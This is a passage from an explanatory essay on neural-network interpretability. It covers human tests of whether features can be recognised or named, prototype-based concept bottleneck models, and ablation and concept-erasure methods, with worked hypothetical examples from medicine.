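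People got about 80% right with example photographs, whichever network the units came from. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to recognise, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. All nine networks are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for present-day models.

The researchers also made the test harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the very ends of the list. The examples stayed the same. Even at the 99th percentile, people's accuracy was sharply lower, and with synthetic examples it fell close to guessing. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Part of the drop is expected because the two new photographs now differ less in activation. But units that people recognised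 easily at the extremes did not reliably remain easy, so a high score on the original test is weak evidence of how a unit behaves elsewhere in its range.

Testing people is slow, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. The score can be used to check every unit in a network, but it predicts how people perform on this kind of test, so it also measures recognition.

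### Finding the odd sentence out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, extended the recognition test to language. They question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be described briefly. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and tell the texts that activate it from those that do not.

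In each trial, a person sees five short texts. Four activate the feature, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the words on which the feature is active, or randomly chosen words in the intruder. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the trials together cover the whole range.

Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. These results are encouraging, but Paulo and Belrose were themselves the test subjects, the features came from a language model with just 135 million weights, and each feature had only 10 to 20 trials. Somebody who gets 10 of 15 right could have a true accuracy from about 42% to 85%, so the average is much more reliable than the score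 for any one feature.

A judge can also spot the intruder without knowing what the feature means. If a feature is usually active on one word near the middle of a text, an intruder with highlighting scattered elsewhere will look odd. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses an AI judge to apply the test to a model of protein structure, prevents this by copying the highlighting pattern from a genuine example onto the intruder. It also found that the feature was active somewhere inside the supposed intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%). For one feature this happened in 22 of 24 trials, so only two were fair tests.

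### Recognition and naming on the same features

Paulo and Belrose also measured naming, at least indirectly. A language model wrote a description of each of the same 56 features, and a model then used the descriptions to judge new texts. This test has two versions. In detection, the model decides whether a text activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted words activate it.

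| Compared with people's success at finding the intruder | Correlation across the 56 features |
|---|---|
| A language model's success at finding the intruder | 0.84 |
| Usefulness of the description, highlighted words | 0.69 |
| Usefulness of the description, whole texts | 0.50 |

If every recognisable feature were equally easy to name, the last two correlations should be about as high as the first. The small number of human trials lowers all three, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since people also saw highlighted words and the description worked better when the model saw them too. The rest suggests that some features are easier to recognise than to describe, or that the language model described them badly. Paulo and Belrose do not distinguish between these possibilities or report how many features people could recognise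 despite a useless description.

Other recent work suggests that descriptions capture only part of what features do. Stammer and colleagues gave a language model the documents that most activate each feature in their concept bottlenecks and had it describe the feature. A second model then predicted the feature's activation on new documents from the description alone. In the better of two setups, predicted and actual activations correlated at 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. In the other setup, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.15.

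In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models looked at generated images for each of 100 features, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was. The researchers then measured how similar the descriptions were. This shows whether observers agree on a name, but they could all agree on the wrong one, and the study didn't check for this by having anyone use the descriptions to sort new images.

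Nobody seems to have trained people to recognise a set of features, collected their descriptions, and tested those descriptions on other people.

### A neuron for song titles

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how convincing a wrong name for a neuron in the language model BERT can be. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

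The sentences that activated neuron 221 most differed between collections of text. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On their own, these would suggest a song-title neuron. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date, such as a report of stadium talks in June 2006. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

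This was not unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the collections. They also looked at the top sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to think the model used. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
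|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% |
| 29 random draws | 14% | 38% |

The random draws show that the top sentences really did have something in common, even when the direction had no known meaning, and that the annotators weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Similarly, the ten easternmost houses in a town may all be bungalows without "east" meaning "bungalow", and in the next town they may be Victorian terraces. Each collection of texts also occupies its own part of BERT's space, so the sentences at the edge differ from one collection to another.

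The annotators made the illusion worse. One saw patterns in just over half of the sets, while another recorded an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

A recognition test might not have exposed the mistake. Someone who had learned "questions about songs" from the Quora examples could do well on new Quora questions from the two extremes and fail only on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

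Their study examined neurons and random directions. Sparse autoencoders may find more coherent features, but they don't remove the problem entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples mainly reflect one or a few languages and miss weaker activations in others. The descriptions still had a median accuracy of about 75%, so descriptions can score fairly well despite this kind of omission.

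### Below the top of the list

A list of the strongest examples can mislead even within one collection. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages. The 500 strongest are all about songs, but only one in five of the other 9,500 is. A page of the top twenty shows nothing but songs, although the name "songs" fits

500 + 0.2 × 9,500 = 2,400

of the 10,000 passages, or 24%. Someone relying on the name would misunderstand the feature most of the time it was active.

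Sampling the whole activation range reveals such cases. When Paulo and Belrose took examples from every tenth of the range, people's accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 78% on the highest tenths. The easiest features remained recognisable even at their weakest activations, but accuracy fell more steeply for the others.

Another test used intruders that activated the same feature at a different strength. Given four of the strongest examples and one of the weakest, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. If the feature had meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have been right about 20% of the time. Given four weak examples and one strong one, it was right only 13% of the time. Some of these features may measure a matter of degree, such as how formal a text is, so that weak examples are milder versions of strong ones, but that does not explain the 13% result.

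Inputs that don't activate a feature also help to explain it. An intruder about football stadiums is easy to spot among questions about songs, whether the feature responds to songs, questions or quotation marks. A near miss, which resembles the activating inputs but doesn't activate the feature, can separate these explanations. If a question about the meaning of a poem doesn't activate the feature, "questions about meaning" is wrong. Near misses serve the same purpose as the mirrored pairs of discs that expose a learner who scores 75% with a simple rule. Stammer and colleagues suggest producing near misses on demand, with an AI system that edits an image to test whether a feature responds to colour or shape.

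### Sorting features into three kinds

An overseer can use these lessons to test whether people can name a particular feature, only recognise it, or do neither. The test requires three groups of people and one set of test cases.

1. Run the network on inputs from at least three sources, and keep one source for the test. From each, take cases from every tenth of the feature's activation range and an equal number on which it is silent. Half of the silent cases should be near misses.
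2. Give the first group feedback training on cases from the other sources, without telling them what to look for. Afterwards, ask them to describe what they learned, and have somebody combine the best answers into one description.
3. Give the second group this description and no examples.
4. Give the third group neither.
5. Have all three groups sort the same test cases, without feedback.

The third group should do no better than chance. If it does, something in the test set gives the answer away, such as the length of the texts. Its score is also the baseline for the other two:

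gain from examples = share correct with examples − share correct with neither

gain from words = share correct with the description − share correct with neither

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also defines an explanation's usefulness as how much it improves people's predictions. The overseer should set the pass mark in advance, based on the accuracy the job needs.

| Group with examples | Group with the description | Verdict |
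|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Nameable |
| Passes | Fails | Only recognisable, so far |
| Fails | Passes | Nameable, but the examples taught badly |
| Fails | Fails | Neither, so far |

Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and the group shown examples scores 84%, the group given a description 61%, and the third group 51%. Compared with the third group, examples added 33 percentage points and words only 10, so the feature is recognisable but not yet nameable. Before accepting that conclusion, the overseer should try the method that worked with the chicks, which is to write a description based on where the successful people looked, and test it on a new group. The result in the third row of the table is possible because one of the people who failed may still have found the right idea, or the description may come from somebody else, as with the retinal photographs.

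If both groups fail, it helps to check how much the trained people agree with one another. When they make the same mistakes, they have probably all learned the same wrong concept, perhaps one that fitted only the training sources. When their answers have little in common, they may have learned nothing, or the feature may combine several unrelated things. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes an automatic measure of whether a set of examples contains several distinct meanings. If the set does, the overseer can divide the examples by meaning and test each group separately. People can still use a combined name for such a feature, such as "songs or dates", even if it is clumsy.

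The scores should also be broken down by activation strength, so that an overseer knows when to trust people's judgement. People may recognise a feature reliably in its strongest cases but hardly at all in its weaker ones.

A clear pattern in the inputs that activate a feature most doesn't show that the network relies on the feature, since random directions in Bolukbasi's study also produced clear patterns. Showing that requires an ablation, which means removing the feature from the network's computation to see whether the answers change.

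Doing the ablation first makes sense because testing people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that their simpler test would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, or 12.5 cents an answer. With ten people per group, 600 practice cases and 100 test cases, the procedure here needs 9,000 answers and would cost about $1,100 per feature at that rate. A language model could replace people for a first pass, and in Paulo and Belrose's comparison the model mostly rated features as less recognisable than people did. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the data used for automatic scoring, and a model may also recognise patterns that people cannot. The overseer still needs to test people on the few dozen features that most affect a decision.

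## Concept bottleneck models that define concepts by example images

Researchers usually collect examples of a feature after training, and the network would work the same way without them. A concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer from a short list of concept scores, can instead use examples to decide whether a concept applies. Colamonaco and colleagues do this in their Prototype-Grounded Concept Models, which define each concept by a set of prototypes, pictures that the model treats as typical of it.

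### From image parts to an answer

Given a photograph of a face, the model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts out parts such as the hair and the lips, and masks everything else.
2. An encoder turns each part into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for each prototype.
3. The part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it resembles, in proportion to the resemblance.
4. The model rounds each concept to yes or no and computes the answer from the results.

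If a part's similarity to prototype j is sⱼ, that prototype gets a share of

exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₘ)]

Suppose a patch of hair has similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to three prototypes. Their shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the model gives these prototypes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for "blond hair", the patch gets

0.665 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.1 + 0.090 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

which rounds to yes.

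A user can inspect all this in a table that pairs each prototype's picture with its concepts. The table defines each concept by the prototypes that have it. For example, if only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" holds for an image when some part of it looks like either one. This is close to defining "metro" by pointing at the metros in Munich and London, except that the network's measure of similarity determines whether a tram also counts.

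Colamonaco and colleagues' definition requires a part to be similar enough to a prototype, but in the formula the shares depend only on relative similarity. If all three similarities in the example fell by five, the shares would stay the same. A part that resembles nothing in the table therefore still gets the concepts of the prototypes most similar to it.

Two safeguards keep each prototype faithful to its picture. Halfway through training, the researchers replace each prototype with the most similar real image part from the training data. The model also passes each prototype's picture back through the encoder, so a prototype can't carry information that its picture lacks. The bird model is an exception. It treats the whole photograph as one part and works on lists of numbers from another network instead of on pictures, so a user would have to guess which aspect of the bird matters.

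| Images | Answer to compute | Prototypes | Concept accuracy: ordinary bottleneck, with prototypes | Answer accuracy: ordinary bottleneck, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured handwritten digits | Their sum | 30 | 99.2%, 99.2% | 99.6%, 99.7% |
| Celebrities' faces | Young, attractive, male | 120 | 81.3%, 78.5% | 84.0%, 83.0% |
| Birds | Species | 350 | 89.9%, 90.0% | 63.6%, 63.4% |

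Prototypes barely reduce accuracy on digits and birds, and reduce it by one to three percentage points on faces. On a fourth dataset, computer-drawn scenes of cubes and spheres, Colamonaco and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of prototypes, though more prototypes also mean more pictures for somebody to check.

### Relabel, remove or add

A person who disagrees with the table can correct it by relabelling a prototype, removing it, or adding a new one. Suppose the first prototype in the hair example actually shows grey hair. Relabelling it as "not blond" lowers the patch's score from 0.64 to 0.04. Removing it instead leaves the other two with shares of 73% and 27%, and the score falls to 0.13. Either correction also applies to every later photograph that resembles the same prototype.

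Colamonaco and colleagues tested two of these corrections on digits. They gave each 3 in the training data a 30% chance of being labelled "1", and each 4 the same chance of being labelled "8". Some prototypes then paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled digits from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The difference between the two methods is within the variation between training runs.

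Each correction depends on recognising what a prototype shows. To relabel a 3 filed under "1", somebody has to see that it is a 3. To remove a prototype that shows background, they have to notice that the concept isn't there. To add one, they have to find a picture that contains the concept, then check the labels the model assigns to it. Almost anybody can do this with digits. Colamonaco and colleagues report no study with users, so it is unknown how many wrong prototypes people would find among 120 pieces of celebrities' faces.

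Users can also intervene in a single case, by overwriting a concept's value or by telling the model that a part resembles a different prototype. In one version, when the user overwrites one concept, the model ignores all prototypes that conflict with the new value, which can change other concepts too. This helped considerably with birds, whose features tend to occur together, but with faces it did slightly worse than correcting one concept at a time.

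All these concepts have names from the start, and the training images are labelled with them. The prototypes let a user check whether "has stripes" responds to stripes, so they test the name but don't replace it. However, a user hardly needs the name to make corrections. If "blond hair" were listed in the table as "concept 7", a person who had learned to recognise concept 7 could still pick out a prototype that doesn't belong.

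### Concepts that arrive without names

Some bottlenecks contain concepts without names. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) compare these to Polanyi's idea of knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. They added 144 concepts that the network learned without labels to 112 named bird concepts, which reduced the error rate in identifying species from 19.9% to 17.7%. Adding only 16 reduced it to 18.3%.

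They also replaced randomly chosen named concepts with the same number of unnamed ones, and the error rate hardly changed. The network's match with the original named concepts declined about as much as in an ordinary bottleneck, so the network was reaching similar answers without simply relearning the missing concepts. An overseer who watched only its accuracy would not have noticed that people could follow less and less of the decision.

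A second model decides from a picture of the road whether a car can go forward, stop, or turn left or right. Sawada and Nakamura looked at where its unnamed concepts were active and found that one responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. They call such a concept an entangled set of things that people can understand separately. "Sign, signal or car ahead" might serve as a clumsy name for it, if a test on new images confirmed that it fits. The comparison with Polanyi is therefore loose. His cyclists and doctors have a skill that they can't describe, whereas nobody has shown that a person can recognise these concepts at all.

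AnyBottle, the method that Stammer and colleagues propose, leaves naming until the end. For images, it starts with 8,192 features from a sparse autoencoder and an opaque classifier that already does the task. It then adds concepts to the bottleneck by repeating three steps:

1. Find the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the opaque classifier.
2. Find the regions of those images that influence the classifier but not the bottleneck.
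3. Of the features active in those regions, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrain.

In one run, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. The finished bottleneck had 34 concepts for ten everyday categories and 166 for 102 kinds of flower. On all six image collections, it matched the opaque classifier's accuracy or fell short by at most about two percentage points. A single prediction can use fewer concepts, and two were enough for the model to become 90% confident that one photograph showed a gorilla.

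The three steps don't favour concepts that people can name or recognise. They include a feature if it helps to reproduce the classifier's answers, so the bottleneck will copy any shortcut the classifier relies on. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they hope people will spot shortcuts more easily among a few dozen concepts than among thousands.

An AI agent names the concepts after testing each one through experiments with images, but it can get the names wrong. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but some of the images that activate the concept seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The images roughly share a mechanical part with a grip. A user who sees "fuel nozzle: present" beside a photograph of a chainsaw would sensibly switch the concept off, which could make a right answer wrong. A user who had studied only the images, without the name,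 might have left it on. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names, but acknowledge that this has not yet been done.

The medical test went least well. The bottleneck needed 447 concepts to sort skin lesions into seven types, and the images that most activated each concept had less in common than in any other collection. One concept was named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", though its images varied a good deal. An overseer would want to ask why body hair should count towards a diagnosis, but may never reach that concept among the 447.

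Language models can also have unnamed concepts by design. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a model whose internal state has three parts: about 33,000 concepts that the company trained it to represent, about 100,000 that it formed in training, and a remainder. The company labels concepts of the second kind by looking at the words they promote most strongly. Some of these lists are easy to name, such as British spellings, or words for "you" in six languages.

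The discovered concepts scored lower on Guide Labs' measure of coherence, mostly around 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the trained ones. The company considers them similarly crisp and useful, but it bases this on ratings from a language model that was given the same lists of words and the labels. It doesn't report asking people to use the labels on new text. Anything the model represents in the remainder lies outside both sets of concepts.

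In *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach. Their network discovers new image categories only in terms of named attributes such as "furry" or "four-legged".

### What looks alike to the network

A prototype-based model is only as understandable as its measure of similarity, whether or not its concepts have names. ProtoPNet, an early design, identifies birds by matching patches of a photograph to patches from the training images, with no named concepts in between. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing. For one prototype they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

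For explanations of this kind to work, the network should rate two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

The researchers took photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head of the bird shown. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for people to see. The network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score. It still named the right species, so a user could not have told from the answer that the explanation was now wrong.

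To test the other direction, they heavily compressed the training photographs for half of the 200 species as JPEGs. After training, they gave the network test photographs of those species with and without compression. The two versions looked almost the same to people, but the similarity to the prototype dropped sharply without compression. The network had learned to rely on traces of the compression, but the matching patches did not show this.

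Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately caused both failures. They describe the first as not very surprising, since networks were known to be vulnerable to such noise. The second is more worrying because it could happen by accident, for example if two hospitals save their scans differently. The researchers urge caution but accept that prototypes are often useful. Training on altered images made the network's matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

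Later designs only partly close this gap. In Colamonaco's model, each prototype contains only its picture, but an encoder still computes how closely a new image part resembles it. Training favours choosing prototypes that match the part pixel by pixel, which should keep the model's measure of similarity closer to ours. The published experiments corrupt the labels but not the images, so they don't show how well this works.

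### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People may also find a match convincing when they shouldn't. *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues at Princeton University, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 participants. Two kinds highlighted regions of the image, and the other two, including ProtoPNet's, matched parts of the image to prototypes.

In one task, people saw a single answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. In another, they saw four possible answers for the same image, each with its explanation but not its name, and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but too little to rely on.

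The 60% figure alone does not show that explanations raise trust, because that requires a comparison with people who saw none. A separate result suggests that people value explanations, since participants said they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and the ratings differed from the network's. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to using these ratings, because people's ratings of vague qualities vary too much to be reliable. It also objects that the study hid the network's activation values and divided the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the decision as the network makes it. The first objection hardly applies to the task of choosing between four answers, because each choice is either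 right or wrong. The second might apply, since the hidden values could have helped people choose. But full explanations can be overwhelming. ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes for each bird species, and the other prototype model had a decision tree with 511 branching points, of which participants saw a much simplified version.

### Ten concepts and one mole

A hypothetical concept bottleneck model uses ten concepts to decide whether a photographed mole needs a specialist's attention. Tests have shown that six of them have accurate names: uneven outline, blurred edge, several colours, wider than six millimetres, raised surface and bleeding. People can learn to recognise concepts 7 and 8 from examples but can't describe them. Nobody has learned to recognise concepts 9 and 10 or been able to describe them. Each concept that is present adds one point, except concept 9, which adds two. The model recommends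 a referral at four points or more.

For one patient, the model detects an uneven outline, several colours, concept 7 and concept 9, which add up to five points. A nurse sees in the photograph that the mole is a uniform brown, so she switches off "several colours". That leaves four points, which is still enough for the model to recommend a referral. She also thinks the mole looks nothing like the examples of concept 7. If she switches that off too, the total drops to three and the model no longer recommends a referral.

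It is less clear what would count as a mistake about concept 7. "Several colours" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the model, so the model can be wrong about it. But the nurse learned concept 7 from the model's labels, so if she disagrees with the model now, she may have failed to learn the concept. The model could still be wrong in the sense that something unusual, such as image compression, has raised a score that would otherwise have been low.

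Suppose the model misreads each concept in a share e of photographs, and the nurse judges it correctly with probability p. If their mistakes are unrelated, then among the cases where they disagree she is right in a share of

e·p / [e·p + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

This is more than half only if p is greater than 1 − e, that is, if she is more accurate than the model. With a model that misreads 5% of photographs, the results might look like this:

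| Concepts | Nurse's accuracy on fresh cases | How often she is right when they disagree | Can she correct them at use time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, nameable | 98% | 72% | Yes |
| 7 and 8, only recognisable | 85% | 23% | Not routinely |
| 9 and 10, neither | 50% | 5% | No |

With 85% accuracy, the nurse would pass most recognition tests, but she would do harm if she overruled the model whenever she disagreed about concept 7. She could overrule it only when she feels sure, provided that a test had shown her to be more accurate than the model in those cases. She could also ask colleagues to vote. If five people with 85% accuracy voted independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, which is better than the model. The real gain would be smaller, because people trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. Getting five opinions on every mole would be impractical,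 but five people could check the prototypes of concept 7 once, before anybody uses the model.

Asking more people about concept 9 doesn't help, because they would be guessing too. The nurse can switch the concept off in the software, but she has no grounds for doing so. After she corrects the colours, concept 9 supplies two of the four points that get the patient referred to a specialist.

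## What examples are worth to an overseer who cannot see what they share

Nobody can recognise concept 9, but the clinic that employs the nurse can still learn about it. The model marks every photograph in which it detects the concept, so the clinic can count those photographs and look up what happened to the patients without working out what the photographs have in common. The examples serve as records, like a pharmacy's list of who received which drug.

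### What remains of the four tasks

An overseer who cannot recognise a concept can do very little to check whether it applies to a case. If two versions of the model disagree about whether concept 9 is present in a photograph of a mole, the overseer can't settle it by looking at the mole. The overseer can still test whether the label is stable by saving the photograph with different compression or photographing the mole again. If the label changes between two pictures of the same mole, the overseer has little reason to trust it.

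Nobody can correct a single label by eye either, but the clinic can make rules about when to use the concept. It can switch the concept off for a whole class of patients, or ask for a second opinion whenever the concept determines the answer.

An overseer who can't see what the examples share can still make some predictions. They can use past rates to forecast how many of next month's referrals will depend on concept 9, and anyone with access to the model can run it on a new case. But the overseer can't look at an unfamiliar kind of patient and foresee that the concept will misfire.

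The overseer has to judge whether the concept should count at all from its effects alone. The clinic's records can show how often the model detects concept 9, how many of those patients turned out to have skin cancer, and whether the rates differ between groups. Recalculating these figures every month reveals drift. If the model detected concept 9 in 12% of photographs in January and 19% in June, either the patients or the cameras have probably changed, and comparing the figures for each camera may show which.

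These counts don't show what the concept contributes. Patients with concept 9 might have cancer more often only because the concept tends to appear with an uneven outline, which the model already takes into account. To find out, somebody has to remove the concept and see which answers change.

### 150 changed answers

In an invented example, a network reads X-rays of injured wrists and answers "fracture" or "no fracture". Nobody can recognise one of its features, number 31. The hospital has 10,000 old X-rays for which later scans settled whether the wrist was broken. It runs the network on all of them twice, once normally and once without feature 31, and 150 answers change. Because there are only two possible answers, the network gets each of those 150 X-rays right in exactly one of the two runs.

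| Patients | Changed answers | Right with feature 31 | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (adults) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Group B (children) | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone | 150 | 90 | 60 |

The feature gains 40 right answers among adults and loses 10 among children, for a net gain of 30. The hospital can improve its results by switching it off for children, even without knowing what the feature is.

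The evidence about children is weaker than the table suggests. If the feature neither helped nor harmed them, chance would still split 70 answers at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time. At the same rates, the hospital would need about 27,000 X-rays for such a split to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. The evidence for a difference between adults and children is much stronger, since chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tries. The hospital should also count missed fractures and false alarms separately, since a rule that prevents 40 false alarms but causes 30 missed fractures may be a bad one.

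Scans show which answers were wrong for the old X-rays, but a child who arrives today has not been scanned yet. The hospital can run the network with and without feature 31 and see that the feature changes the answer. In the audit, the answer with the feature was wrong in 57% of the cases where it made a difference. That is a reason to prefer the answer without it, but nobody can tell from the feature's presence whether this child is among the 43% for whom the answer with the feature is right.

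However, a doctor can reread the X-ray and look for the fracture. Sending every changed answer to a doctor would mean rereading only 1.5% of the X-rays. This works because doctors can recognise a fracture even though they can't recognise feature 31. It would not work for a task at which the network is much better than any doctor.

### What it means to remove a feature

The figure of 150 depends on how the hospital removes the feature. In an ablation, something has to take the place of the feature's activation, and researchers variously use zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these choices remove different amounts of information. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured what a replacement value v does to a neuron's signal:

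λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. Suppose the neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4 and, for the true statement, Δ = −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = 1, the full signal for "true". Setting it to 4 gives λ = 0, no signal either way, and setting it to 2 gives λ = −1, the full signal for "false". Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, twice the full signal for "false", so zeroing the neuron doesn't remove the signal.

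The hospital should therefore try several replacements and see whether the results agree. It also needs a comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change some answers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing part of a vision network with making random changes of the same size. If random changes to the wrist network flipped 140 answers, the hospital could conclude very little from the 150.

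Removing one concept can also damage others. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), an ideal erasure changes the answer on every input that has the concept and on no others. Because a neuron may respond to several concepts, the paper proposes suppressing it most strongly at activation levels typical of the unwanted concept alone.

### Parts that make up for one another

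A network may also hold the same information in more than one place. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-studied example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, parts that carry information from one word to another, are largely responsible for this prediction. The score for "Mary" normally exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

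Somebody who removed only the three main heads would conclude that they hardly matter, and removing a single backup from the intact model would be just as misleading. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each part twice:

growth = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

An irrelevant part has little effect either time, while a backup's effect grows. Ranking heads this way separated the known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. The method works only if researchers already know which parts to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC was 0.40, no better than guessing.

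Ahmad and colleagues explain the compensation differently. In their account, the other parts already push against the main part in the intact model, rather than waiting in reserve, and removing the main part eases that opposition. One neuron in Google's Gemma 2 model lowers the score for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal. Of 81 parts they examined in four models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the main signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. The researchers had picked parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

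On either account, ablation can understate how much a network relies on a part. The hospital's audit correctly measures what happens when feature 31 is switched off and everything else responds, but the 150 changed answers are a poor measure of how much the network uses the underlying information. Removing one feature might not be enough to stop the network from using that information.

### Erasing information that is spread out

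Concept erasure is meant to remove a piece of information completely from a network's internal states. It needs labels, but a machine can supply them, so nobody has to see the pattern. A widely used method, LEACE, edits the states so that a linear classifier can predict the concept no better than it could without using them. A linear classifier only multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not cover more flexible classifiers, and that a later part of the network may still recover the concept from other information left in place.

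The guarantee has a gap, even when the internal state is a single number. Suppose that number is always 0 for women and either −1 or +1, equally often, for men. Both groups average 0, and a classifier that ranks people from low to high puts a random man above a random woman half the time, an AUC of 0.5. But a classifier that checks whether the number is far from zero identifies every man.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a similar gap in real networks. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the internal states of two networks that had processed chest X-rays. Then they trained linear and more flexible classifiers to recover each one. The table shows their AUCs before and after erasure:

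| Information | RAD-DINO, linear | RAD-DINO, flexible | BiomedCLIP, linear | BiomedCLIP, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |

In RAD-DINO, a network made for radiology, the flexible classifier could still predict the patient's sex almost perfectly. Even the linear classifier did better than the guarantee seems to allow, perhaps because Askari and Golnari erased the information from single X-rays but tested on each patient's average.

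This incomplete erasure changed which sick patients the diagnostic programs wrongly declared healthy. Before erasure, the programs with BiomedCLIP made this error 16.7 percentage points more often for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure cut the difference to 5.4 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the error had been 2.7 points less common than in the largest group, but after erasure it was 3.5 points more common. An overseer could find both effects without knowing how an X-ray reveals age. But the three attributes were erased together, so the results don't show which erasure was responsible, and they rest on only three training runs.

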